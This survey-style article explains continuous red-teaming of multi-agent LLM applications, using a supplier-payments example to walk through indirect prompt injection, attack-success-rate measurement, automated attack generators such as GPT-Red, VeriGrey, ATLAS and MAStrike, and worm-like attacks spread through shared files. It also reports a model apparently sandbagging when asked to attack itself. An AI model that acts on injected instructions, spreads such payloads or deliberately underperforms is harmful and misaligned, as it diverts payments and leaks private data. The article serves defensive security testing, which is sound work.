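# Continuous Adversarial Testing of Multi-Agent LLM Applications: Verifying Attack Success and Measuring Transfer Between Agents

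## Multi-agent LLM applications and how they are attacked

A multi-agent LLM application is software in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on one task and exchange messages, memory or files. Each agent has its own role and tools. Companies use these applications for work with distinct steps, such as handling invoices or writing and reviewing code. Using several agents also gives an attacker more places to start, because text that an outsider gets one agent to read can cause another to take a harmful action. Security teams look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Models, instructions and tools change often, so the results soon go out of date, and teams that want to rely on them have to repeat the attacks on each new version.

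### Agents, tools and hand-offs

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a model plans, calls tools, observes the result and adjusts its next action. A tool is a function, such as a database search or a bank transfer, that the surrounding program runs at the model's request. The program returns the result to the model as text. Memory holds what an agent needs from one step or session to the next, and is called shared memory when several agents read or write the same store.

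In many applications, an orchestrator agent splits the task, passes the parts to specialist agents and collects their answers. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calls this layout a star, since every message goes through the centre. It compares the star with a chain, where each agent receives the previous agent's output, and a mesh, where agents write to one another directly. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, counts a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect each other's output, even if they all run on the same model.

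Whatever the layout, agents usually hand off work as text. The program places one agent's message, or a record that agent wrote, in the next agent's input alongside the developer's instructions. Nothing in that input reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, traces agent hijacking to this mixture. It describes the problem as a new form of an old fault in computer security, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

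### The supplier-payments application

A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. An intake agent reads the suppliers' emails and summarises each one. A records agent checks the summary against a shared file of every supplier's contacts and bank account, and can update the file. A payments agent can transfer money to the account listed there. An orchestrator assigns the work and passes results between the agents. The intake agent cannot edit the file or move money.

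The attacker is an outsider who can only email the company. They want to replace a real supplier's account number in the file with their own, so that the next payment goes to the attacker.

This application is simplified but realistic. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, runs a practice target named FinBot for people who want to learn such attacks. It simulates a vendor-management platform whose agents handle onboarding, fraud detection, invoices and communications (OWASP, *FinBot CTF Is Live*, 2026). Criminals have begun attacking real applications. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, carried invoices for about $88,000 and posed as messages from the target company's founders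 or chief executives. They looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader but also contained hidden instructions for an agent reading them.

### Prompt injection and the threat model

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application as a user would, for example when a dishonest employee tells the orchestrator to skip an approval rule. It is indirect when it arrives in content that an agent reads while working, such as the supplier's email. CAISI's "agent hijacking" is a form of indirect injection. The payload is the attacker's text or file content meant to change an agent's behaviour.

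Injection is hard to distinguish from plain lying here. An email falsely stating that a supplier has changed banks gives the model no instructions, and it might deceive a human clerk too. The company loses the same money either way, so its testers should try both kinds of attack and record which one they used.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, change and try, and what counts as harm. Yang and colleagues classify attackers by starting position: outside the system, at its user interface, in control of one or more agents, or in control of shared parts such as the orchestrator or the memory store. Because position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, they also ask for the attacker's capabilities and persistence, and the party and property being protected. The supplier-payments attacker closely fits the "malicious content provider" class in *SoK* (Dehghantanha,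 2026), a separate survey of attacks on agents. This kind of attacker controls something an agent may read and never needs to use the agent.

For the supplier-payments application, the threat model might assume that the attacker sees only the company's replies, does not know the agents' instructions, and can send any number of emails. It might define harm as a change to a supplier's bank details that nobody with authority at the company approved. Small changes to these assumptions matter a great deal. For example, an attacker who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox can write from the right address and answer follow-up questions. The company could infer little about that attacker's chances from a low success rate for an attacker without that access.

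### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Each CAISI test scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one that the agent finds in its data. For the supplier-payments application, the legitimate task might be to pay this month's stationery invoice, and the malicious one might be an emailed request to use a new account number.

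Suppose testers write 20 scenarios and run each one ten times. The attack works nine times out of ten in two scenarios, twice out of ten in six, and never in the other twelve. Altogether, the bank details change in 30 of the 200 runs.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Scenarios in which most attempts succeed | 2 of 20 | 10% |
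| Scenarios broken at least once | 8 of 20 | 40% |

All three rows describe the same 200 runs. The bottom figure can only rise as testers add attempts, so it can't be interpreted without the number of attempts per scenario. The top figure depends on how the testers spread their effort. If they had run each of the two weak scenarios 50 times, with the same nine-in-ten result, the rate per attempt would have been 102 of 280, or 36%, with no change in the application.

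Published attack success rates can rise sharply with repeated attempts. In tests of a 2024 Claude model that CAISI reported in January 2025, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed a wider gap for a version that operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The success rate against that version was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

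If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 57% and *k* at 25, success would be almost certain. CAISI measured 80%, so the chance of success must have varied widely, with attacks nearly always failing in some scenarios and succeeding quickly in others. The average success rate describes none of these scenarios well. When an attacker can send emails at almost no cost, the share of scenarios broken at least once is probably a better guide to the company's potential losses.

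The numerator depends on which event counts as success. In the 200 runs above, the intake agent might have passed on the attacker's request in 120, the supplier file might have changed in 30, and a payment might have gone out in 18. A report could give the ASR as 60%, 15% or 9%. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluation works in their survey compute an ASR, but these works count different events, so their figures can't be compared directly. They want each figure reported with its unit (per run, per message or per agent) and the event that counts as success.

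*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents. Its abstract reports that 67% of the agents were vulnerable to at least one violation of their permitted scope, and that 43% of attempts at indirect injection through tool outputs succeeded. The first figure is a share of agents and the second is a share of attempts. The 67% therefore means that four of the six agents failed at least once, but it doesn't measure how often they failed.

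### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Testing the agents one at a time takes fewer resources and shows which one is at fault. But in the supplier-payments application, every agent could pass its own test while the application as a whole remained vulnerable. The intake agent can do nothing worse with the hostile email than summarize it, because it has no dangerous tool. The payments agent may well refuse to act on the same email, because a stranger is asking for money to go to a new account.

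When the application runs as a whole, the payments agent never sees the email. The intake agent accurately reports that the email gives new bank details for the supplier. The orchestrator passes this on as a routine update, which the records agent enters in the supplier's file. The payments agent then pays the account on file, as its instructions require. A stranger's claim is now in the company's records, though no agent did anything that would look wrong if it were tested alone.

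"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) applies the term to agents that browse the web and run code. In its experiments, a malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45 to 64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time with certain pairings of model and orchestrator. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes the failure as starting when agents trust one another's messages by default.

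Splitting a job between agents also removes a check that a single agent could make. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case where one agent extracts a value, such as an account number, from untrusted text and another uses it in a tool call. The second agent receives the value without the context that might have cast doubt on it. Impersonation is another risk. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker who gets one agent to pass for another, such as a worker for a manager, can issue orders that the other agents will follow.

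The best controlled evidence on division of labour comes from Hagag and colleagues. Their attacker is different, a malicious user who openly asks for something harmful. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o, now an old model. As a standalone agent, it refused 75 at the planning stage and completed 10. When an orchestrator divided the same tasks among four specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell to 45 and completions rose to 31. Each specialist received only a small step, such as clicking a button or filling in a form field, which gave it little reason to refuse.

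Adding agents did not always make the application less safe. In another version, the orchestrator gave a single executor one action at a time, and completions fell to 3 of the 100 browser tasks. On harmful coding tasks, however, the same arrangement raised the completion rate from 9.4% for the standalone agent to 25%. Either result would be hard to predict from testing the parts separately, so a tester has little choice but to attack the application as it will run.

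Researchers have seldom checked whether the division of labour causes a given failure. One way to check is to give a single agent all the tools and the same email, and see whether the bank details change as often. Yang and colleagues identified 21 works that needed a comparison of this sort, and only six included one. A company does not need the comparison to find out whether its application is safe today, but it does need it to decide what to repair, because a fault that a single agent would also show calls for a different remedy from one that arises in the hand-offs.

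### Propagation and transfer

Propagation is the movement of an attack from one agent to another within a running system or between connected systems. For example, the attacker's request propagates when it passes from the intake agent to the orchestrator and then to the records agent. Each step from an affected agent to the next is called a hop. The attack can also outlast the run through the supplier file, so next month's payment will still go to the wrong account even if someone deletes the email.

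An attack transfers when it is found on one target and also succeeds on a different one. For example, testers might take the email that worked on the supplier-payments application and send it to a copy that runs on another model, or to another company's invoice system. The attacker sends the text to each target separately, and the targets pass nothing to each other.

Propagation within a system does not imply transfer between systems, nor does transfer imply propagation. An email could pass through all four agents at one company and fail at the first agent everywhere else. Another could deceive intake agents at fifty companies but stop there each time, because every records agent requires a phone call before changing an account. The two also need different remedies, because barriers between agents limit propagation, whereas transfer depends on weaknesses that different targets share. CAISI's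 *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, and some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, which shows that models share some weaknesses. The results do not show how far any of those attacks would have moved through a team of agents.

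### Risk categories and what a test has to answer

Many practitioners start from the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* to name what can go wrong. OWASP (2025) published it on December 9, 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. Its ten categories are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The supplier email involves at least four of these: it redirects the agents' goal, corrupts shared memory, relies on unverified messages, and sets off a chain of failures that ends in a payment.

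The list helps testers notice attacks they might have left out, but it is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues compiled 193 threats to multi-agent systems with the help of generative AI, then scored 16 security frameworks against them. Material from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the list, ranked first with 65.3% coverage. A problem's place on such a list also doesn't show how common it is. The August 2026 edition of OWASP's separate top ten for LLM applications again put prompt injection first, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

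The company with the supplier-payments application also needs measurements that categories don't provide. It needs to know whether an attack succeeded, and the supplier file is better evidence of that than an agent's message saying it has made the change. It needs to know where else the same email works, since next year's application may run on a different model. It also needs to know whether the application has got worse since the last version. A falling ASR is not enough to rule that out, because agents that refuse every change of bank details will stop the attacker but also turn away suppliers that really have changed banks.

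## How attacks are generated against a whole workflow

Testers can write hostile emails for the supplier-payments application by hand, but an application that changes every few weeks needs more than they have time to write. Many testers therefore use an attack generator, a program in which a language model proposes attacks, tries them on the target and revises them. Most generators follow this loop and differ mainly in which parts of the application the attacker may tamper with and how much the generator can learn from a failed attack.

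### The loop

The tester first chooses a goal, such as changing an account number in the supplier file, and an entry point, such as the body of one email to the intake agent. A large application has more routes to harm than a person is likely to think of, so *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang et al., 2026) generates them automatically. It lists what each tool requires to run and what it changes, then links two tools whenever one tool's effect can meet the other's requirement. It follows these links backwards from a tool that could do the harm until it has a complete route. In the supplier-payments application, it might start at the bank transfer, step back to the function that edits the supplier file, and end at the function that reads email.

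Across four target models in a simulation with 914 tools, 19.2% of the method's scenarios ended in harm. The better of two rival methods, which left the choice of tools to a language model, reached 10.5%. The users' requests were harmless and some scenarios had no attacker, so these figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

Next, the generator proposes an attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a generator that draws on a library of known techniques and a memory of past successes and common failures, sorted by risk, goal and threat model.

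Before running the proposed attack, the program should check that a real attacker could carry it out. This check is important for automated testers because a generator will use any method that is scored as a success, and the quickest way to change the supplier file is to edit it directly. In the supplier-payments threat model, the attacker can write anything in an email, including text that imitates a message from the orchestrator, but cannot send a message on the orchestrator's own channel. The check should accept the imitation in the email and reject a message placed on that channel, even if the wording is identical.

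The generator then runs the attack on a copy of the application in a known starting state, and a verifier decides whether the attack reached its goal. If the attack fails, the generator reads the feedback the tester allows, which could be the final reply, the list of tool calls or the whole transcript. It revises the attack and tries again until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, Jain, Hartmann and Li use an attacker model that reads the defender's replies and changes its approach between rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1%, so a test without these revisions would have found almost no successful attacks.

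### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, then used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call GPT-Red the largest safety training run documented at the time. Under its threat model, it can change one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, in the target's run. For example, if the target searches the web, GPT-Red can replace a single search result. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can query the target a limited number of times.

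GPT-Red writes a draft to a file and passes it to a query tool. The tool inserts the draft at the agreed place, runs the target and returns what the target did. It can also return comments from judging models and the probabilities the target assigned to its own words. GPT-Red edits the draft and tries again, then submits a final version.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the query tool helped by giving it to an attacker model without GPT-Red's training. In one setup, the model wrote independent attacks and succeeded if any of them worked. In the other, it had the same number of queries but could build each attempt on the last. The model succeeded more often in the second setup, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

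In some training tasks, the attacker must extract a secret PIN that the target has been told to protect. This is an extreme example of how feedback can narrow a search. Independent guesses at a four-digit PIN could take thousands of tries. GPT-Red learned to ask questions that narrow the range, and 14 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number in 10,000. Injected instructions seldom allow such a systematic search, but a tool call that stops halfway can still rule out many draft attacks at once.

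OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its defenders improve against each other. Each round starts with a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red experiments on the defender and submits one attack. The training program discards the experiments, checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the defender continue from that point. It then scores both models and adjusts each towards the behaviour that earned a reward.

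GPT-Red earns a reward only if the attack it submits obeys the threat model and achieves the goal. The submitted attack is run again from scratch, so a lucky success during the experiments doesn't count. The defender succeeds only if it ignores the injected instructions and finishes the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing all work.

The validity checks combine ordinary code with language-model judges. They can require the correct format for a tool's output or limit its length. When an attack replaces an image, they can require the new image to keep the facts the user needs. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, though they base this on a qualitative assessment and give no error rate. Some tricks are hard to exclude. In one exercise, the defender's instructions forbade Unicode symbols, so an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader recorded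 a violation. This technically counted as a success, but it hardly exposed a weakness worth fixing.

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against many defenders with different strengths made a single trick less effective, and the attacker began to target each defender's weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one of them did not always beat the others. A company can have the same problem on a small scale if its generator finds one email that works and rewords it 100 times, because the 100 successes are evidence of only one weakness.

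To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection and replaced the human attacks with new ones. The defender was GPT-5.1, by then several versions old. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI figures reported in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). Part of that gap probably comes from the repeated queries, since the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better once it had the query tool. A separate test on ten data-theft tasks provides better evidence for the effect of GPT-Red's training, because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tools. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues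 acknowledge that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

The test closest to a real business involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent from Andon Labs ran the machine, talking to customers on Slack, tracking stock, setting prices and ordering products. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. Its attack on the real system included false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Testing a single machine doesn't give a success rate, but the same procedure would suit the supplier-payments application. Testers could let a generator practise on a copy and then make a few attempts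 on the real system, with fake suppliers and no real money.

### Learning from a failed attack

Most attempts fail, and learning only that an attempt failed gives the generator little information for improving it. Suppose the intake agent discards one hostile email as spam, while another reaches the records agent, which looks up the supplier and then stops. Both attacks fail, but the second is clearly the better one to revise.

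*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) detects such differences from the sequence of tool calls. It adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that makes many small changes to an input and keeps the versions that trigger new behaviour. Conventional fuzzers identify new behaviour by tracking which parts of the program's code run. This works badly for agents because the same code runs whether the model reads a file or overwrites it. VeriGrey therefore records each tool call with its arguments. It keeps a failed attack for further revision if the attack produced a new sequence of calls, and it gives more revisions to attacks that introduced a new tool or a new transition between tools.

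A language model revises the failed text, using the user's task and the tool calls that followed. It tries to present the attacker's task as a necessary part of what the user asked for, since agents tend to ignore instructions unrelated to their work.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for single agents. For each user task, the generator had 100 runs to achieve about nine malicious goals. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the goals at least once, compared with 37.7% for a simpler fuzzer that ignored tool calls and revised attacks at random. VeriGrey's rate fell to 59.6% without the tool-call feedback, and to 44.0% with the feedback but without revisions that tied the attack to the user's task. The feedback helped most with the hardest goals, which often take many steps. Removing it halved the rate on those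 goals, from 43.3% to 21.6%.

The differences between models are harder to interpret because the same model powered both the attacker and the target in each case. VeriGrey reached 81.7% with Qwen-3 and 47.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Qwen-3 may be easier to fool or better at writing attacks.

An agent can make a new sequence of tool calls without getting closer to a harmful action. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) measures progress more directly, by how far the injected text has led the agent through a risky workflow. For the supplier-payments application, a tester could give an attack partial credit when the new account number reaches the orchestrator, and more when the records agent tries to save it.

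Another option is to ask the target why the attack failed. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, separated diagnosing a failure from proposing the next attack. In the usual arrangement, where separate sessions of the model do both from a record of the failed run, the overall ASR was 57.3%. It rose to 63.2% when the target's own session made the diagnosis and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt, but fell to 46.2% when the target's session did both.

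The target diagnoses well because its session still holds everything that shaped its decision. In the settings where Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from the session before asking for a diagnosis, the attack success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. The target is worse at proposing attacks, partly because it refuses more often. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when it also had to write the next attack. Refusals don't explain all of the weakness, however. With one agent framework, GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate with openly malicious requests still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues regard this as consistent with sandbagging, meaning that the model wrote weaker attacks than it could have, but they don't claim to know why. A company that builds its tester from the model it is testing could therefore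 conclude that its application is secure when the tester had refused to attack or written weak attacks.

The evidence looks stronger for the advantage of self-diagnosis than for the weakness of self-proposal. A follow-up on GPT-5.5 tested direct and indirect attacks on two frameworks, and the division of labour did best in all four settings. But in three of the four, the target working alone did slightly better than the usual arrangement, the reverse of their order in the main results. The appendix itself does not specify the attack budget or the number of repeated runs, so small differences deserve little weight.

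### Choosing where to attack a team of agents

The methods so far revise what one agent reads. With several agents, an attacker must also choose where to attack, since a request that fails at one agent may succeed when it arrives through another. The security company Dreadnode built ATLAS to search over these routes. One of its test systems, described in *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems*, resembles the supplier-payments application. An intake agent passes work to a reconciliation agent, which delegates to a treasury agent that can transfer money. The treasury agent refuses a direct request to pay an unknown account, but makes the payment when the request arrives as a routine note from the reconciliation agent.

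ATLAS keeps a running estimate of six kinds of defence, including how strictly the target system controls its tools, how easily requests pass from agent to agent, and how well it keeps memories separate. It then picks one of eight attack modes. As Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming* explains, each mode combines a way of framing the request, an entry point and a number of messages. One mode might place a false claim of authority in a message between two agents and build it up over three turns.

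ATLAS treats the choice of mode as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. The process has states, actions that lead from one state to another with some probability, and rewards. The value of a state *s* is the most reward that one can expect to collect from there:

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

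Here *R* is the immediate reward for action *a*, *P* is the chance that the action leads to state *s′*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An attempt with little chance of success may therefore still be the best choice if it leads to a position from which the next attempt will probably work. When an agent agrees in words but calls no tool, ATLAS also resends the request as a message between agents, to get an agent further down the line to act.

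*ATLAS* reports an attack success rate of 85.9% with 5.7 queries per goal, tested on 25 goals in four simulated business settings with four target models. GOAT, the best of three rival methods, reached 82.5% with 10.7 queries. With so few goals, the 3.4-point lead may mean little, and the lower query count is more convincing.

MAStrike, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MASTRIKE*, starts from a different assumption: the attacker already controls some of the agents. The question is which ones are most worth controlling, and the answer uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a group's result among its members. For a system with *n* agents, let *v*(*C*) be the attack success rate when the attacker controls the set of agents *C*. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

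φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *C* that leaves out agent *i*, and |*C*| is the number of agents in it. In words, the attacker takes over the agents one at a time, and φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average rise in the success rate when agent *i* falls, over all possible orders.

Suppose that the attacker wants the payments agent to pay a false account. MAStrike doesn't let the attacker control the agent that holds the dangerous tool, so three agents remain. Testers might measure these invented rates:

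| Agents under the attacker's control | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Intake | 0% |
| Orchestrator | 30% |
| Records | 30% |
| Intake and orchestrator | 30% |
| Orchestrator and records | 60% |
| Intake and records | 90% |
| All three | 90% |

An attacker can compromise three agents in six orders. The intake agent adds nothing to the attack's success rate in the two orders where it comes first, or when it comes second after the orchestrator. When it comes second after the records agent, it raises the rate from 30% to 90%, or 60 points. In each of the two orders where it comes last, it adds 30 points. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, (0 + 0 + 0 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 6 = 20 points. The same calculation gives 20 for the orchestrator and 50 for the records agent, and the three values add up to the 90% success rate the attacker gets by controlling all three agents.

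The intake agent would have seemed harmless if tested alone. Its Shapley value equals the orchestrator's because it can supply the false evidence that makes the records agent convincing when corrupted. Since the two values are equal, they don't show which agent an attacker should combine with the records agent. MAStrike therefore also calculates an interaction index for each pair, which measures how much more the two agents contribute together than separately. In this example, the index is +45 for intake and records and −15 for orchestrator and records, so MAStrike would choose intake and records, which succeeds 90% of the time.

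To measure *v*(*C*), Xu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the agents in *C* with coordinated messages that looked harmless but supported the attack, while the other agents behaved normally. They tested all 64 possible sets of the six agents open to attack in their finance system, and a sample of sets in larger systems. For a new task, MAStrike estimates the values from similar tasks and uses them to pick which agents to attack. An attacker model then writes manipulations for all of these agents together and revises them after each failure.

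When MAStrike controlled two agents in a system running on Claude Opus 4.7, it succeeded on 61.8% of tasks, while none of four earlier methods got above 1%. Those methods also write their attacks differently, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from choosing the right agents. The Shapley values are probably more useful to a defender than the success rates. A few agents accounted for most of the risk, but which ones depended on the task. For example, an agent that retrieves transactions was critical in payment tasks and unimportant elsewhere. Some agents with high individual values were less effective when attacked as a pair.

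### Why the success rates cannot be compared

These rates come from attackers with very different powers:

| Source and method | What the attacker may change | What the generator may see | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red | One tool response or a few ordinary files | The user's latest message and sometimes the target's full run | 84% of competition scenarios |
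| Zhang and colleagues, VeriGrey | Outside content that a tool returns | The user's task and every tool call | 70.7% of goals at least once, with GPT-4.1 |
| Kang and colleagues, separate critic and proposer | The user's request or outside content | The target's own diagnosis | 63.2% of tasks |
| *ATLAS* | The request, a tool's output or a message between agents | Every agent's tool calls | 85.9% of attacks, averaged over four models |
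| Xu and colleagues, MAStrike | The behaviour of two agents | All roles, connections and messages | 61.8% of tasks, on Claude Opus 4.7 |

The choice of target model can affect success rates more than any other factor. In a wider test of ten models, ATLAS succeeded 62.9% of the time against GPT-4.1, 38.6% against the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. MAStrike's 61.8% success rate was against Claude Opus 4.7, the next version. The two Claude results can't be compared directly, because the tasks were different and MAStrike's attacker began with two agents already under its control.

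The rules for success differ too. For most categories of attack, Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent* requires that a dangerous tool run, but it accepts a verbal agreement for goal hijacking and memory poisoning. MAStrike counts an attack as successful when the target tool runs. Under that rule, a low success rate can also mean that the system is bad at its tasks. In the customer-management tests, the system running on GPT-5.5 completed none of its legitimate deal or communication tasks, so its resistance to attacks in that domain is weak evidence of security.

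None of the five exactly matches the attacker in the supplier-payments application, who can send emails but cannot read the company's tool calls or write messages between its agents. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) comes closer. Its attacker controls only outside content, and an attack counts only if that content has its intended effect after passing through several agents. The company can still let a generator see internal records while searching for attacks, because a real attacker might find the same email by luck or persistence. But the generator should be allowed to change only the email. The company should report runs that begin with a compromised agent as a separate figure, which estimates how much damage to expect once one of its agents is compromised.

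## How an attack passes from one agent to the next

The hostile email in the supplier-payments example works only if the false account number gets from the intake agent to an agent that can edit the supplier file or move money. How far it gets depends on the channels between the agents and on what each agent does with the text before passing it on.

### Channels between agents

The most direct channel is a message from one agent to another. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injection could spread this way through a system of connected agents, according to the review of earlier work in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026).

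An attack can also pass between agents inside a delegated task. The delegating agent usually puts the task in its own words, which can remove all of the attacker's wording. One example comes from Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each worked for a different person. According to the blog post *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the attacker sent one agent a short message asking it to help a fellow agent settle in and report back. The agent wrote its own friendly introduction, so a filter looking for the attacker's wording would have found nothing in the messages between the two agents. Over five messages, the other agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contacts.

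An attack stored in shared memory can take effect later. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) built an email worm on this principle, which *Share-Borne AI Virus* also describes. The email assistants in their study automatically indexed incoming mail and later retrieved the hostile message while drafting new mail. The supplier file can carry a false account number from one month to the next in the same way.

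People can even carry an attack between agents that have no software connection. Suppose the company's accountant sends the corrupted supplier file to an outside auditor, who asks a personal AI assistant to summarise it. Agents at both companies have now read the false number, though they have never exchanged a message. Testers who map only the software connections would miss this route.

### What has to happen at each hop

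At each hop, the next agent must read the payload. The payload must then survive that agent's processing, which often involves writing a summary or a note in memory. The agent must write what remains somewhere another agent will read it, and the last agent in the chain must act on it. When an attack fails, it matters which step stopped it. A failure because the intake agent dropped the account number from a long email is much weaker evidence of safety than a failure because the records agent recognised the fraud.

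Suppose testers follow 100 hostile emails through the supplier-payments application. The intake agent passes the new account number to the orchestrator in 80 cases. The orchestrator forwards 40 of those to the records agent as routine updates. In 12 of those 40 cases, the records agent saves the number and the payments agent pays the attacker. The three hops succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so the end-to-end rate is

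0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

or 12%.

The multiplication is exact because each rate covers only the attacks that survived the previous hop. If testers instead saved time by trying one set of attacks on each agent separately, and measured rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the true end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It would be 0.3 if every attack that fooled the last agent also fooled the other two, and 0 if every such attack failed at an earlier agent. It would be 0.12 if the hops were independent, meaning that success at one hop didn't change the chance of success at the next.

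Agents that share a base model probably aren't independent, because wording that works on one copy is likely to work on another. Suppose half of the attacks succeed 90% of the time at every hop, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each hop, across all attacks, is 50%, and multiplying the averages for three hops gives 12.5%. The true end-to-end rate is the average of 0.9<sup>3</sup> and 0.1<sup>3</sup>, which is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

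Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an email bland enough to get past a suspicious intake agent may be too bland to make the records agent change anything. The safest approach is to test each agent on what the previous agent actually wrote.

### An attack carried by ordinary files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, the CISPA Helmholtz Center and elsewhere, measures an attack's survival at each hop between agents. The researchers built 36 simulated workflows, each with 3 to 12 people who have one personal assistant each. A fixed schedule determines who asks for what. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to read a report and later to draft a handover note, which Bob's assistant then reads. The settings range from customer support and healthcare operations to social gatherings.

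Each assistant has private memory and files. It can't message the other assistants and acts only when its user asks. They all run in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents that keeps their memories in a text file between tasks.

The attack starts in one poisoned file and has two parts, a goal and a set of carrying instructions. The goal is what the attacker wants the assistants to believe or do, from a harmless preference for a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The carrying instructions tell an assistant to remember the goal and include it in the files it writes later. In the main experiments, these instructions also tell the assistant to send each new file to the attacker's server, which returns it with an intact copy of the whole attack inserted.

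For each target model, an AI agent ran a separate search for carrying instructions that worked on 12 development workflows, and people steered it when it stalled. The researchers then tested the instructions unchanged on the 36 new workflows, with goals not used in the search. They ran each workflow twice per model, and every assistant in a run used the same model. The results therefore include any advantage the attack gains from a shared model, but don't measure it separately.

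The researchers distinguish two degrees of infection. In goal infection, an assistant's memory keeps the attacker's goal. In full infection, it also keeps enough of the instructions that carry the attack to spread it further. An assistant with only goal infection may still do what the attacker wants, but is less likely to pass the attack on intact. A language model labeled each memory file and each document the assistants wrote, and the researchers found no errors when they checked its labels by hand.

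### Hop survival

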